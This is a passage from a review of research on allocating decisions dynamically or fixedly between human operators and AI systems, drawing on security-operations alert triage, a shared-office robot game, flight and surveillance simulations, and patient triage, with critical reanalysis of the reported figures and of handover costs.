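The AI's autonomy could also depend on what the team is currently doing. In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and colleagues gave 103 participants ten short written scenarios about how much autonomy an AI teammate should have in incident response. They then interviewed 22 of them about how an adaptive AI would affect their team. They concluded that an AI's autonomy can change over the team's work cycle, depending on how formal and predictable the tasks are in each part. An AI would presumably get more autonomy when collecting standard evidence from an infected computer than when working out what an unfamiliar intruder wants.

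This study measured preferences, and nobody in it handled a real or simulated attack with the AI, so it can't show whether teams that vary autonomy by phase miss fewer attacks. Preferences still matter to a designer because analysts may override or work around an allocation they dislike. But the firefighting experiment is a reason for caution about relying on preferences, because nearly half its participants didn't notice a large difference in how many decisions the robot kept.

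Phase has a practical advantage over workload as a trigger because a team usually knows when it has moved from watching for attacks to containing one, without estimating mental effort from sensors. However, the team can be wrong about which phase an attack is in. Mohsin and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach. During those months, a system that set its autonomy by the phase the team declared would have kept the autonomy level meant for ordinary monitoring.

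Allocating decisions by predictability also ignores how many alerts are waiting. Analysts may have the least time when an attack is least predictable, so a rule that returns decisions to them whenever the work becomes unpredictable could overload them.

### Moving an alert between three modes

*A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheme, A2C, in which the amount of human involvement depends on the alert. An alert moves through three modes in order: automation, augmentation and collaboration.

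1. A component called the rejector compares the alert with known rules and patterns. If it finds a match, it passes the alert to a classifier, which identifies the threat and responds automatically.
2. If the rejector finds no match, it defers the alert to an analyst and may add relevant context. The analyst decides with the help of this and other information, such as reports on current threats.
3. If the analyst still can't reach a conclusion, they start what Tariq and colleagues call collaborative exploration. The analyst and a collaborator, which can be an AI, examine the logs together and look for more evidence until the analyst is satisfied.

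The allocation is mixed-initiative, because the AI starts the move to augmentation and the analyst starts the move to collaboration. Collaboration, the last step, addresses cases such as a new attack, which the AI and the analyst may both get wrong when they work separately. Ordinary deferral methods, which pass hard cases to a person, ignore this possibility because they generally assume that at least one of the two can get the answer right.

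Tariq and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and KDDCup99, a public set of labelled network connections. They trained the classifier on only some of the categories in each dataset and simulated experts with different levels of competence.

| Performance | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | KDDCup99 (network connections) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 37.38% | 33.43% |
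| With deferral to a simulated expert | 64.75% | 35.18% |
| With collaborative exploration | Up to 81.24% | Up to 96.24% |

Automation scores badly partly because of how the tests are designed. A classifier trained only on even digits will misread every odd digit as an even one, so it will score poorly on a test full of odd digits. On the network data, deferring to the simulated expert added less than two points, while collaboration added up to 61. That difference depends on how much the researchers assumed the expert and the collaborator knew. In a further simulation, language models played both roles and detected up to 85.7% of intrusions of a kind new to them, but none of these tests involved human analysts.

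There is some evidence from human participants that augmentation alone helps. *ContextBuddy* (2025) presents a system that learns from analysts which background information to show with an alert. In a study with 13 people, non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with the system and validated them in 24% less time. The sample is small, and experienced analysts might benefit less because they already know which information to look for.

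A2C's three steps respond to novelty and to an analyst's uncertainty, but not to the length of the queue. An unfamiliar alert goes to an analyst however many others are waiting. If the analysts are too busy to open it, deferring the alert has the same result as ignoring it.

### Learning from analysts' corrections

A rejector with fixed rules will keep sending analysts the same kind of alert even after they have judged it harmless many times. One remedy is to train a system on the analysts' past decisions. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes such a system, which ranks alerts and can automate triage decisions. But it may also copy decisions analysts made in a hurry.

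*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes L2DHF, a system that instead uses analysts' corrections to improve its choice of which alerts to defer. This adds continuing feedback to the learned deferral described earlier. A predictive model first gives each alert a priority, such as critical, high, medium, low or normal. If the alert matches one that analysts have already validated, the system uses the analyst's priority. Otherwise, a program trained by reinforcement learning either accepts the predicted priority or defers to an analyst. The analyst confirms or corrects the priority, and the program uses the answer to adjust its later deferrals.

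They compared it with baseline systems on UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, two public datasets of network traffic with labelled attacks. On UNSW-NB15, accuracy on critical alerts was 13–16% higher and the system deferred 37% fewer alerts. On CICIDS2017, accuracy on critical alerts was 60–67% higher and false positives fell by 52%. The number of alerts given the wrong priority on that dataset fell by 100% for critical alerts and 98% for high-priority alerts.

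If L2DHF got every critical alert in CICIDS2017 right, and this was a 60–67% improvement, the baselines must have got at least 37% of them wrong. A SOC whose present system does much better than that should expect a smaller gain. The reduction in deferrals is more encouraging, because a system can easily raise accuracy by deferring every alert to people, and L2DHF deferred less often.

The repository saves work but also preserves mistakes. If an exhausted analyst marks a critical alert as low priority, the system will override the predictive model on every matching alert until someone corrects or removes the entry. Jalalvand and colleagues propose periodically retraining the model on the validated alerts and then deleting old ones from the repository. This would limit the repository's size but could pass the mistake on to the model. A second analyst could check a sample of entries, particularly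 those made at the end of a shift.

A system that learns which alerts to defer can also send analysts more than they can handle. A cap on cases per person, as in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, would limit the number, but the designer would then have to decide what should happen to the alerts above the cap.

### How much of the queue should people review?

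Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a SOC that acts automatically on every alert above its cap. In their example, software raises an alert for 98.4% of attacks and for 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review a random share $p$ of the alerts, where

$$p = \min(1,\ C/R)$$

$C$ is the number of alerts that analysts can review in a given time and $R$ is the number that arrive. An analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. The probabilities that the SOC acts on an attack, $D$, and on a harmless event, $F$, are then

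$$D = 0.984\,[\,0.90\,p + (1 - p)\,], \qquad F = 0.143\,[\,0.05\,p + (1 - p)\,]$$

The first two columns of results below come from the paper. The last two apply the same equations to 10,000 events, of which 200 are attacks, the same proportion as in the paper's example.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection | False alarms | Attacks missed | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 | 6 | 1,238 |
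| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 | 8 | 1,066 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 | 23 | 70 |

As analyst capacity rises from 12% to 100% of alert volume, false alarms nearly disappear but detection falls. These values come from a model whose inputs were chosen for illustration rather than measured in a security operations centre.

Detection falls because the software acts on every alert that nobody reviews, and this action always works under the model's assumptions. Without review, the software therefore stops every attack it flags. Review can't reveal attacks that the software missed, and analysts wrongly dismiss one in ten of the attacks it flagged. With full review, detection is $0.984 \times 0.90 = 0.885$.

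The result reverses if unreviewed alerts lead to no action, and teams ignored most alerts in the global study that Mohsin and colleagues cite. Detection in this model is then $0.984 \times 0.90\,p$, which is about 11% when analysts review 12% of alerts and 88.5% when they review everything, so hiring more analysts improves detection. More generally, if automatic action stops a share $r$ of the flagged attacks that nobody reviews, additional review raises detection whenever $r$ is below 0.90, the share that analysts catch among the flagged attacks they review.

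In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, $D$ and $F$ both change linearly with $p$, so the best capacity is either no review or full review, not somewhere in between as they conclude. In the example, more review prevents about 67 actions on harmless events for each additional attack missed, however much the analysts already review. The SOC should therefore review everything if missing an attack does less than about 67 times the harm of acting on a harmless event, and nothing if it does more. Including a fixed cost per review would change this threshold, but the best choice would still be no review or full review.

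An intermediate amount of review would be best if analysts became less accurate as they reviewed more alerts, or if they started with the alerts where review helped most. The paper lists its assumptions of constant accuracy and random selection among its limitations. Both are unrealistic for a SOC, so an intermediate amount may well be best in practice, but finding it would require data on how accuracy changes with workload.

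The formula for $p$ also shows how a growing queue can shift decisions to the AI without anyone intending it. Suppose analysts can review 400 alerts in the time that 1,600 arrive. They review 25%, and the AI decides the rest. If an attack doubles the number of alerts, they review only 12.5%. The AI then makes a larger share of the decisions, even though the kind of alert and the AI's permissions are the same. Fixing the allocation on paper doesn't prevent this, so a designer has to plan which alerts the AI should take when there are too many for the analysts.

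### Autonomy by function or by load

Mohsin and colleagues propose five autonomy levels for a SOC, from manual work to almost complete independence, and match them to tasks. Blocking an internet address already known to be malicious gets an autonomy of 0.8–1.0 on a scale from zero to one. Classifying phishing emails with human review gets 0.4–0.7, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw gets 0.1–0.3. Autonomy, $A$, falls as a task becomes more complex or riskier, and trust in the AI reduces that fall:

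$$A = 1 - (1 - T)(\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)$$

In this formula $T$ stands for trust, $C$ now stands for complexity and $R$ for risk, and the two $\lambda$ terms are weights.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, complexity is 0.6 and risk is 0.8. With trust at 0.4, autonomy is 0.58, a level at which the AI prepares actions and waits for approval. If trust rises to 0.7 after months of good performance, autonomy rises to 0.79, and the AI acts by itself except in unusual cases. So the allocation can change over time. Trust also depends partly on the AI's uncertainty, so a SOC that recalculated trust for every alert could give unfamiliar alerts more human attention.

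The formula has no term for the number of alerts waiting or the state of the analysts, so it gives the same autonomy at the start of a quiet shift and at the end of a busy one. It also sets autonomy to 1 when trust is complete, however risky the task, so a SOC that wanted people to approve shutting down a hospital's servers would need a separate rule. Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with a language-model assistant in a simulated SOC, but they don't test whether ignoring workload does any harm.

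Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) make analyst capacity central to *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. They use 74,909 real alerts with analysts' verdicts to compare three models that choose which alerts analysts should see. Many alerts look identical to the software, so the researchers group them into 503 clusters and measure how many clusters each model can select before more than 10% of the selected alerts are harmless.

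| Model | How it selects alerts | Harmless share at 32 clusters | Clusters before exceeding 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Learns from rewards for good escalations | 0.0% | About 299 |
| Autoencoder | Looks for departures from harmless alerts | 0.7% | About 85 |
| Isolation forest | Looks for unusual combinations of features | 4.1% | About 55 |

A controller then uses whichever model selects the smallest share of harmless alerts at the number of clusters the analysts can handle. The analysts' capacity therefore affects which alerts reach them. They still judge every alert they receive, but the software in effect closes the rest.

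Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend the reinforcement learning model when capacity is high and the isolation forest when a SOC needs precision at low volume. Their figures give little reason to switch, since the reinforcement learning model selects no harmless alerts at any capacity below 299 clusters. At 300, the harmless share jumps to 21.4%. A stronger reason to use several models is that they select almost entirely different clusters, so a SOC relying on one would miss threats that another would find.

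The perfect score also needs careful interpretation. When the researchers ranked individual alerts instead of clusters, only about half of the reinforcement learning model's 10,487 top-ranked alerts were real threats. They regard clusters as the valid unit because a ranking can't separate identical alerts, but the size of the discrepancy makes it hard to predict what an analyst would experience. They also varied capacity as a setting in the analysis rather than observing analysts whose queue grew and shrank during a shift.

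### Language models that triage alerts

Language models can both score an alert and investigate it, by looking up the user, searching logs and writing an explanation. Wei and colleagues' system, CORTEX, divides this work among several AI agents. One agent identifies the kind of behaviour an alert concerns, others collect evidence from the organisation's tools, and another weighs the evidence and writes a report. The system escalates the alert if any line of investigation suggests that it needs action.

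The researchers tested CORTEX on recorded investigations from working SOCs and compared it with a single language model, with and without tools. F1 is a score from zero to one that combines the share of alerts needing action that the system finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| System | F1 on alerts needing action | Reported false-positive rate | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
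| Single model, no tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 28 seconds |
| Single model with tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 44.6 seconds |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152.4 seconds |

It is unclear what the false-positive rate measures. Wei and colleagues describe it as the share of errors among alerts that CORTEX judged not to need action, but such errors would normally count as missed threats, which are worse than false alarms. If the description is accurate, CORTEX was wrong about roughly one in seven of the alerts it dismissed, and a SOC could hardly let it close alerts alone.

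A SOC could offset CORTEX's extra time by running copies in parallel. One copy, working through one alert at a time, could handle about 567 a day, so eight could keep up with 4,484 a day. Together they would process over 100 million tokens a day (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with about 19 million for the single model with tools. During a sudden rush, a SOC could use the single model for most alerts and keep CORTEX for the doubtful ones. This would allocate alerts by load between two AI systems, but the paper doesn't test it.

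Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, try to save time by shortening the model's reasoning. They train models on explanations of three to five short points, selected for their influence on the answer, instead of the usual ten to fifteen steps. A model in the cloud identifies the general type of threat and sends the alert to a specialised model on the organisation's own computers. Their system identified threats with 93.7% accuracy, 4.1 percentage points higher than a model that writes out its full reasoning, and took 40.6% less time. An analyst can also check its short explanations quickly, which would help if the analyst had to take over an alert.

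Both papers evaluate how well AI systems judge alerts, but neither compares ways of dividing the decisions between AI and analysts. Ndichu and colleagues find a wider gap in the field, which has produced many sophisticated systems but little evidence of how well they perform in working SOCs. They grade studies by where the evidence was gathered, with production and field studies in the top tier and tests in simulation or on public benchmarks such as CICIDS2017 in the next. Only a small number of their 87 core studies reach the top tier.

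One of those is a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, a language-model assistant for analysts, which the survey classes as vendor evidence. Companies also advertise AI agents that quickly investigate alerts from start to finish. To show that allocation by situation works in a SOC, a vendor would have to compare the number of attacks missed during shifts when the AI's authority changed with the alert queue and during shifts when it stayed fixed.

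## Does dynamic allocation beat fixed allocation in direct comparisons?

Experiments comparing people doing the same work under dynamic and fixed allocation go back to at least 1988. They provide fairly consistent evidence that dynamic allocation beats leaving everything to a person. There is much less evidence that it beats a sensible fixed division of the work between a person and an AI, because few experiments included such a division.

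### What a fair comparison needs

The dynamic and fixed conditions should use the same task and the same AI. If the AI in the dynamic condition has extra abilities, any improvement may come from those abilities rather than from dynamic allocation.

A dynamic allocation should be compared with the best fixed allocation a designer could have chosen beforehand. In the earlier example of the overloaded person, a dynamic system with an error rate of 11% would beat always using the person or always using the AI, but lose to the timetable. Yan and colleagues partly met this requirement in simulation by comparing switching with the better of two fixed policies. Choosing the fixed allocation after seeing the results makes the comparison too hard on the dynamic one. If researchers test four fixed allocations and pick the highest scorer, some of its score is probably due to luck.

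The situation must also vary enough during the work to change who is the better decider. Researchers can vary the demands while keeping the kind of task the same. In *Development of an Autonomous Manager for Dyadic Human-Machine Teams*, for example, Frame, Boydstun and colleagues (2019) gave people four image identification tasks at once, alongside a simulated automated partner, and varied how quickly the images refreshed.

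Researchers need to measure errors, speed and workload as well as people's preferences, because people may prefer an allocation under which they perform worse.

A stricter test checks whether the timing of the switches matters. Passing work back and forth gives people breaks and variety, which might help even if the switches came at random. *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* (Frame, Boydstun and Lopez, 2019) cites a 2003 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues that separated the effect of timing from the effect of switching itself. People performed better when their own physiological signals controlled the automation than when it changed in the same pattern regardless of those signals.

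### An adaptive robot against four fixed ones

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk et al., 2024) compared an AI with adaptive autonomy to four AIs with different fixed levels of autonomy. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played a computer game in which a person and a robot process deliveries in an office. Each person played three eight-minute rounds with one version of the robot.

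Only the person can pick up documents and only the robot can pick up the labels for them, so the two have to work together. Either can answer the doorbell to accept a delivery, and they can share the book sorting. A finished folder or a shelved book earns five points, and a piece of trash in the bin earns one. Players see only what is in front of their character, so they can miss the bell.

The robot's autonomy determined what it did when it ran into a problem or noticed a more urgent job:

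| Autonomy | The robot's behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | Stops or carries on with its current job until the person gives a command |
| Low | Asks the person what to do |
| Moderate | Suggests what to do next and waits for approval |
| High | Does what it thinks best and informs the person |
| Adaptive | Uses any of these, depending on the situation |

In every version, the person could command the robot to do something else. Even the highly autonomous robot could only suggest changes to what the person was doing.

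Salikutluk and colleagues based the adaptive robot's rules on earlier research and a pilot study. They used five criteria:

- how confident the robot is that it can do a job correctly
- how much harm a failure would do
- what the robot believes the person is doing and can see
- whether the person or the robot would do the job better
- whether the change requires the person to behave differently.

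For example, if the robot was sure which colour of label the person needed, it brought the label without asking, and otherwise it asked first. The pilot study had shown why this might help when one participant, surrounded by green documents, complained that the robot was going to bring a blue label.

| Autonomy | Average score | Books sorted | Folders completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 25.4 | 16.6 |
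| High | 210.9 | 25.1 | 17.0 |
| None | 206.0 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 25.5 | 14.8 |
| Low | 197.4 | 23.0 | 15.6 |

According to the abstract, team performance was best with the adaptive robot. That group had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score between groups was statistically significant. The largest difference, 22.6 points between adaptive and low autonomy, was not significant after the researchers corrected for making ten comparisons. Without that correction, it would probably be significant if all 30 rounds per group were independent.

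The more important gap is the 9.1 points between adaptive and high autonomy, the best of the fixed levels. Scores within each of these groups had a standard deviation of about 36 points, so the gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take roughly 250 independent scores per group, and the experiment had 30 rounds from ten people. It was too small to show whether one of the two robots is better or they are equally good.

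The averages also suggest that the adaptive group's lead came almost entirely from trash, which the researchers had told participants was less important. At five points each, books and folders earned the adaptive group about 210 points and the high-autonomy group 210.5, assuming every completed folder reached the shelf.

Teams with the adaptive or highly autonomous robot accepted significantly more deliveries than the other three groups, and the paper reports no significant difference between those two robots. Both could answer the doorbell without asking. This is good evidence for letting the robot answer the door, but a designer could make that a fixed rule.

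The experiment did not include the fixed allocation that a careful designer would probably have chosen. Each fixed robot used the same level of autonomy for every job. A better fixed robot would sort books and answer the door on its own, but ask before bringing a label. Much of the adaptive robot's behavior could have been set this way before the game started. The parts that depended on the situation were mainly its confidence about the label and its estimate of what the person was doing.

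Mistakes in the game also did little harm. The researchers deliberately made the robot misjudge some label colours, but people usually prepared a document to match the wrong label or asked for another one. In all rounds with the highly autonomous robot, participants threw away only ten wrong labels. A robot that becomes more cautious when it is unsure gains little if its mistakes are so easy to repair. Salikutluk and colleagues expect adaptation to help more in tasks where both the human and the robot can make more serious errors, which is plausible but needs its own experiment.

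### Beating a person who works alone

Older experiments often compared dynamic allocation with a weaker baseline. *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment* (Morris, Rouse and Ward, 1988) describes two experiments in which people identified targets on a screen while doing a tracking task, which requires continual small corrections to keep a display steady. In one condition people had no aid. In another they decided when a computer should take over target identification, and in a third a program decided, using models of human performance.

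People performed better overall with the aid than without it, and better when the program allocated the work than when they allocated it themselves. Their need for help depended on the previous state of the tasks as well as the current one, so a trigger based only on the current state can provide help at the wrong time. However, the computer was never permanently responsible for identifying targets, so the results can't show whether people would have done best by leaving all the identification to it and concentrating on the tracking.

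*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a flight simulator study, has almost the same three conditions. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter on a mission that included striking ground targets, refuelling in the air and avoiding missiles. They flew with no assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that recommended taking over and let the pilot accept or refuse.

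| Average | No assistance | Pilot switches on autopilot | AI proposes takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64.37% | 81.25% | 88.75% |
| Missed strikes | 33.33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Reported workload (out of 20) | 14.37 | 13.37 | 12.62 |

These are large improvements, but practice could explain part of them. Participants flew the three conditions in the order shown and then repeated them in the same order. The mission was essentially the same each time, and the flights with AI proposals came, on average, two sessions later than the unassisted flights. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, while the autopilot controlled only altitude and heading. Paul and colleagues present this as a pilot study and report neither the number of participants nor statistical tests.

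Frame, Boydstun and Lopez's report for the US Air Force shows most clearly how much the result depends on what dynamic allocation is compared with. Their "Autonomous Manager" divides four surveillance tasks between an analyst and automation. When the team's performance falls below a set level, the manager gives the worst-performing task to the other party. When performance is acceptable, the manager checks the analyst's heart rate, a rough sign of workload. If the rate is too high, automation takes over the analyst's weakest task, and if it is too low, the analyst takes over automation's weakest task.

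Frame and colleagues tested the manager only in computer simulations, with no human participants. Over 10,000 runs, the team averaged 66.33% with the manager and 49.96% when the simulated analyst did everything. They report an average improvement of about 11%, but the two averages differ by more than 16 percentage points.

In these runs, each party's average ability at a task stayed constant. The report also calculates the score if the more able party kept each task throughout, which is 66.79%. That is a fixed allocation, and it did slightly better than the manager. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. If the analyst's ability $H$ and the automation's ability $A$ are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%, the better of the two averages

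$$\mathbb{E}[\max(H, A)] = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 100\% \approx 66.7\%$$

while either one alone averages 50%. The gain therefore came from giving each task to whoever was better at it, and a designer who knew that beforehand would have had no need to switch. The manager is still useful to a designer who doesn't know, because it finds a good division by trial and error.

Frame and colleagues also ran simulations in which both parties' abilities changed abruptly one, three or six times. They compared these results with an analyst working alone too, but the missing comparison is easy to estimate. Suppose a designer chooses the better party for each task at the start, and all abilities are then redrawn at random. The choice is right until the first change and no better than chance afterwards:

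| Equally spaced changes | Fixed allocation chosen at the start | Always using the better party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| One | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Three | 54.2% | 66.7% |

The manager's reported improvement over the analyst alone fell only slightly, from 11.47 points with no changes to 10.79 with three, so the manager would probably have beaten this fixed allocation by a wide margin. Frame and colleagues call the abrupt changes a worst case for the manager, but such changes hurt a fixed allocation more. Real analysts tire gradually, and automation usually performs about the same from hour to hour, so switching between them would help less.

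When one party was an expert at every task and the other a novice, the manager gave nearly all the work to the expert and scored within one percentage point of the expert working alone.

### Pooled results on performance

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies, published between 2000 and 2025, that compared dynamic with fixed allocation in human participants. Performance was about 0.35 standard deviations better with dynamic allocation (95% interval 0.10 to 0.60). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the dynamic condition would outperform one from the fixed condition about 60% of the time. Measures related to safety, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, improved by about 0.30 standard deviations.

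The main difficulty is that the comparison group mixes fixed automation with people working without automation. If half the studies found a gain of 0.6 over unaided people and the other half found a gain of 0.1 over fixed automation, the average would also be 0.35. In that case, an organisation that already uses fixed automation could expect very little from making it dynamic. Johnson finds the weakest results where workload was low or the fixed automation already handled the task well, which fits the argument that switching gains little when one party is better throughout.

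Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis can't show whether dynamic allocation beats fixed allocation, because few of its 106 experiments involved delegating decisions. In most, people received an AI's advice and made the final choice themselves, so the finding that human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone applies mainly to advice. It provides little evidence for or against dividing decisions between people and AI.

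Dynamic allocation has usually performed better than unaided people, but it is unclear whether it performs better than well-chosen fixed allocations. The shared-office experiment compared it with fixed allocations that used the AI, but these were crude and the groups were small. In the Air Force simulation, the manager matched but did not beat a good fixed allocation when abilities were constant.

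### Workload

The evidence that dynamic allocation reduces workload is somewhat stronger. In Johnson's analysis, people reported a workload about 0.50 standard deviations lower, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.75. This figure comes from the same mixture of comparison groups, but some individual studies compared dynamic and fixed allocation directly. In de Visser and Parasuraman's 2011 experiments on supervising robots, people reported less workload with adaptive automation than with fixed automation or no automation.

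The benefit of dynamic allocation seems to depend on what triggers it. In Johnson's analysis, systems that responded to the person's state produced the largest gains, while those that responded to poor performance produced the smallest and least consistent ones. Some people found it stressful to know that the system would take over as soon as they faltered. A system that waits for errors also acts late, after overload has already done some harm.

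A study of simulated triage shows how dynamic allocation can increase the burden instead. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to send pandemic patients to intensive care, a hospital ward or home. The professionals first worked alone, then with advice from an AI, then shared the patients with an AI under dynamic allocation, and finally watched an AI decide about everyone. The study therefore included fixed allocations in which either the person or the AI made every decision.

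Under the dynamic allocation, the AI gave each patient one to three points for the severity of their symptoms. It then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of up to four characteristics that the professional had chosen to prioritise. Patients with 2.5 points or more went to intensive care, and other patients with 1.5 or more went to the ward. For example, if a professional prioritised parents and people under 60, a 40-year-old parent with average symptoms would score $2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$ and go to intensive care. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was left, the AI passed both to the professional. It decided such cases itself when there were enough beds.

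The professionals liked that giving some patients to the AI was faster than working with advice. But most also found it hard to keep an overview, because every bed the AI filled was one they could no longer use, so they felt they had to watch the AI's patients as well as their own. Two trusted the AI with its patients and felt no such pressure. These are impressions from interviews with very few people, only six of whom tried the dynamic allocation, and everyone went through the conditions in the same order. The mechanism is still convincing, because when decisions draw on the same limited resource, a person who gives some of them to an AI has fewer decisions to make but almost as much to keep track of.

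The office experiment didn't include a workload questionnaire, but the numbers of messages and commands roughly indicate how much coordination each robot required. The low-autonomy robot sent about 73 messages in an eight-minute round, the moderate one 38, the adaptive one 21 and the highly autonomous one five. People gave about 30 commands per round to the robots with no or low autonomy, 17.5 to the adaptive robot and 16 to the highly autonomous one. Adaptation required much less coordination than constant supervision, but a fixed high level of autonomy required even less.

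### Preference

People don't necessarily prefer the allocation that works best. In the aerial-search experiments, they performed better when the program decided who would identify targets, yet preferred to decide for themselves. But Morris and colleagues also found that having the aid available improved people's performance even while they worked without it, though only when they controlled the allocation. Perhaps people work more calmly or plan better when they know they can call for help at any moment, but the result alone can't establish the reason.

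The health professionals leaned towards the design in which the AI only advised them. The strength of this preference is unclear, because the paper variously reports that three, five and all seven of them favoured that design. Four were interested in dynamic allocation, particularly once the AI was "more mature", and the professionals valued being able to overrule how the AI divided the patients. They were uncomfortable watching the AI decide everything, even though it followed priorities they had chosen. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel in control when they can quickly see the effects of their choices, which instructions given beforehand don't allow.

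Each participant in the office experiment used only one robot, so the ratings don't measure which robot people would choose. The adaptive robot scored 3.6 out of five for intelligence, compared with 2.6 for the robots with moderate and high autonomy and 2.1 for those with low or no autonomy. Only the difference from the robot with no autonomy was statistically significant. The adaptive robot scored 3.9 for capability, which was lower than the scores for low, moderate and high autonomy, but not significantly.

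The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. People wanted the robot to answer the door and sort books without asking, but they resented it suggesting what they should do, even when the suggestions were sensible. One participant was already on the way to the door and was annoyed when the robot asked them to accept a delivery. People seem to object more to an AI assigning them work than to an AI taking over work.

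People are also willing to give up only some of their work. Salikutluk and colleagues cite a 2014 field study of software for choosing electricity tariffs, in which users could set the software's level of autonomy. Half chose the middle level, half kept the lowest, and nobody let the software switch tariffs entirely on its own.

Letting the AI propose a change and the person approve it, as in the flight simulator, might combine the better timing of automatic allocation with the control people want. But this works only if people notice and respond to the proposals. In the office, people accepted about 66% of the moderate robot's suggestions and 42% of the adaptive robot's, and they answered only 27% of the low-autonomy robot's questions. Some said they had missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work, so overloaded people, who most need the AI to take over, may be the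 least likely to notice its proposals.

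## What does switching cost, and when is a fixed allocation better?

In the shared-office game, the worst result of a missed message was a delivery that nobody accepted. Handing over a decision about a cyberattack or an aircraft is riskier, because the situation keeps changing while the receiver notices the message, works out what is going on and decides. Someone may also have to establish afterwards who was responsible. A fixed allocation avoids many of these difficulties, but it sometimes leaves a decision with the wrong party.

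### One handover, minute by minute

Suppose an AI in a security operations center has been handling alerts about a company's file server for two hours. At 14:10 it finds the server sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address and passes the case to an analyst who is working on another investigation. She sees the message at 14:11. She spends four minutes learning that the AI has already closed two alerts about this server and suspended one account, and another minute deciding to disconnect the server, which has kept sending data for the six minutes since the AI found the transfer.

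Whether the AI should have asked her depends on how much better she decides and how much harm the delay does. Let $n$, $u$ and $d$ be the minutes she needs to notice, understand and decide, and let $w$ be the harm done by each minute of waiting, measured in errors. If the AI could have decided at once, the handover is worthwhile only when

$$L_A - L_H > w\,(n + u + d)$$

Suppose the AI would get 30% of such cases wrong and the analyst 10%, so that handing a case over prevents 0.20 errors on average. If each minute of waiting does as much harm as 0.02 errors, a six-minute wait cancels 0.12 of that benefit and the handover is still worthwhile, but a ten-minute wait cancels all of it.

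She could save four minutes by skipping the reading, but that helps only if her error rate stays below 18%. If it rises above 26%, the AI should have kept the case. Pressing people to answer quickly can therefore make handing them a case worse than leaving it with the AI.

The analyst spends most of her six minutes catching up, because she hasn't followed the case while the AI was deciding. Fitts and colleagues foresaw this problem for human monitors. A designer can shorten this time by having the AI list what it has done and ruled out, or can reduce $w$ with a holding action that is easy to undo, such as blocking the server's outgoing traffic while the analyst reads. Fewer holding actions are safe for a car at motorway speed.

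The information that comes with a handover may also be out of date. In their master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied a ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead to film the route. The road may change between the drone filming it and the vehicle getting there. Thirty-three people watched simulated missions on video and decided whether to take control. When the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, they intervened more often but didn't take significantly longer to decide. Andersson and Othman suggest giving operators a recap of the drone's footage and an indicator of how old it is.

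Andersson and Othman gave participants two practice requests because earlier research had found that people respond faster after their first and second requests to take over. A supervisor who gets one request a year will respond much like a beginner, so tests with practised people will underestimate the delay in systems that rarely hand over.

### Why handovers arrive at the busiest moment

Dynamic allocation can give people more work at the busy times when it is supposed to relieve them, because the AI hands over the cases it can't judge, and hard cases tend to come together. Suppose a security operations center receives 100 alerts in a quiet hour and the AI hands over 5% of them. During an attack it receives 200 an hour, many of them unfamiliar, and the AI hands over 20%. Handovers rise from five an hour to 40. If each takes an analyst six minutes, the work grows from half an hour to four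 hours in every hour, so the center needs four analysts instead of one.

A workload trigger moves decisions the other way, from the person to the AI, but the switch still takes some of the person's attention. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person who has to approve each change must read the prompt, evaluate it and respond, and that these small decisions add up when the person is already doing several things. If the system makes the change without asking, the person avoids that work but may have to interrupt a task to find out what happened.

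Returning decisions to the human causes another peak in workload. An analyst who has just come through a rush may get 30 half-finished cases from the AI as soon as her measured workload falls. Returning them a few at a time would help, as would letting the AI finish the cases it has started. Both make the allocation slower to adapt, so the AI keeps some decisions longer than it would if they were allocated by error rates alone.

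### Losing track of who is in charge

Mode confusion occurs when someone acts on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing or controlling. If the analyst thinks the AI is still handling a case that it has passed to her, nobody decides it. If both treat the case as theirs, they may take conflicting actions, such as the analyst restoring an account that the AI then suspends again. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill describe the boundaries between human and automated control under dynamic allocation as fluid and sometimes conflicting.

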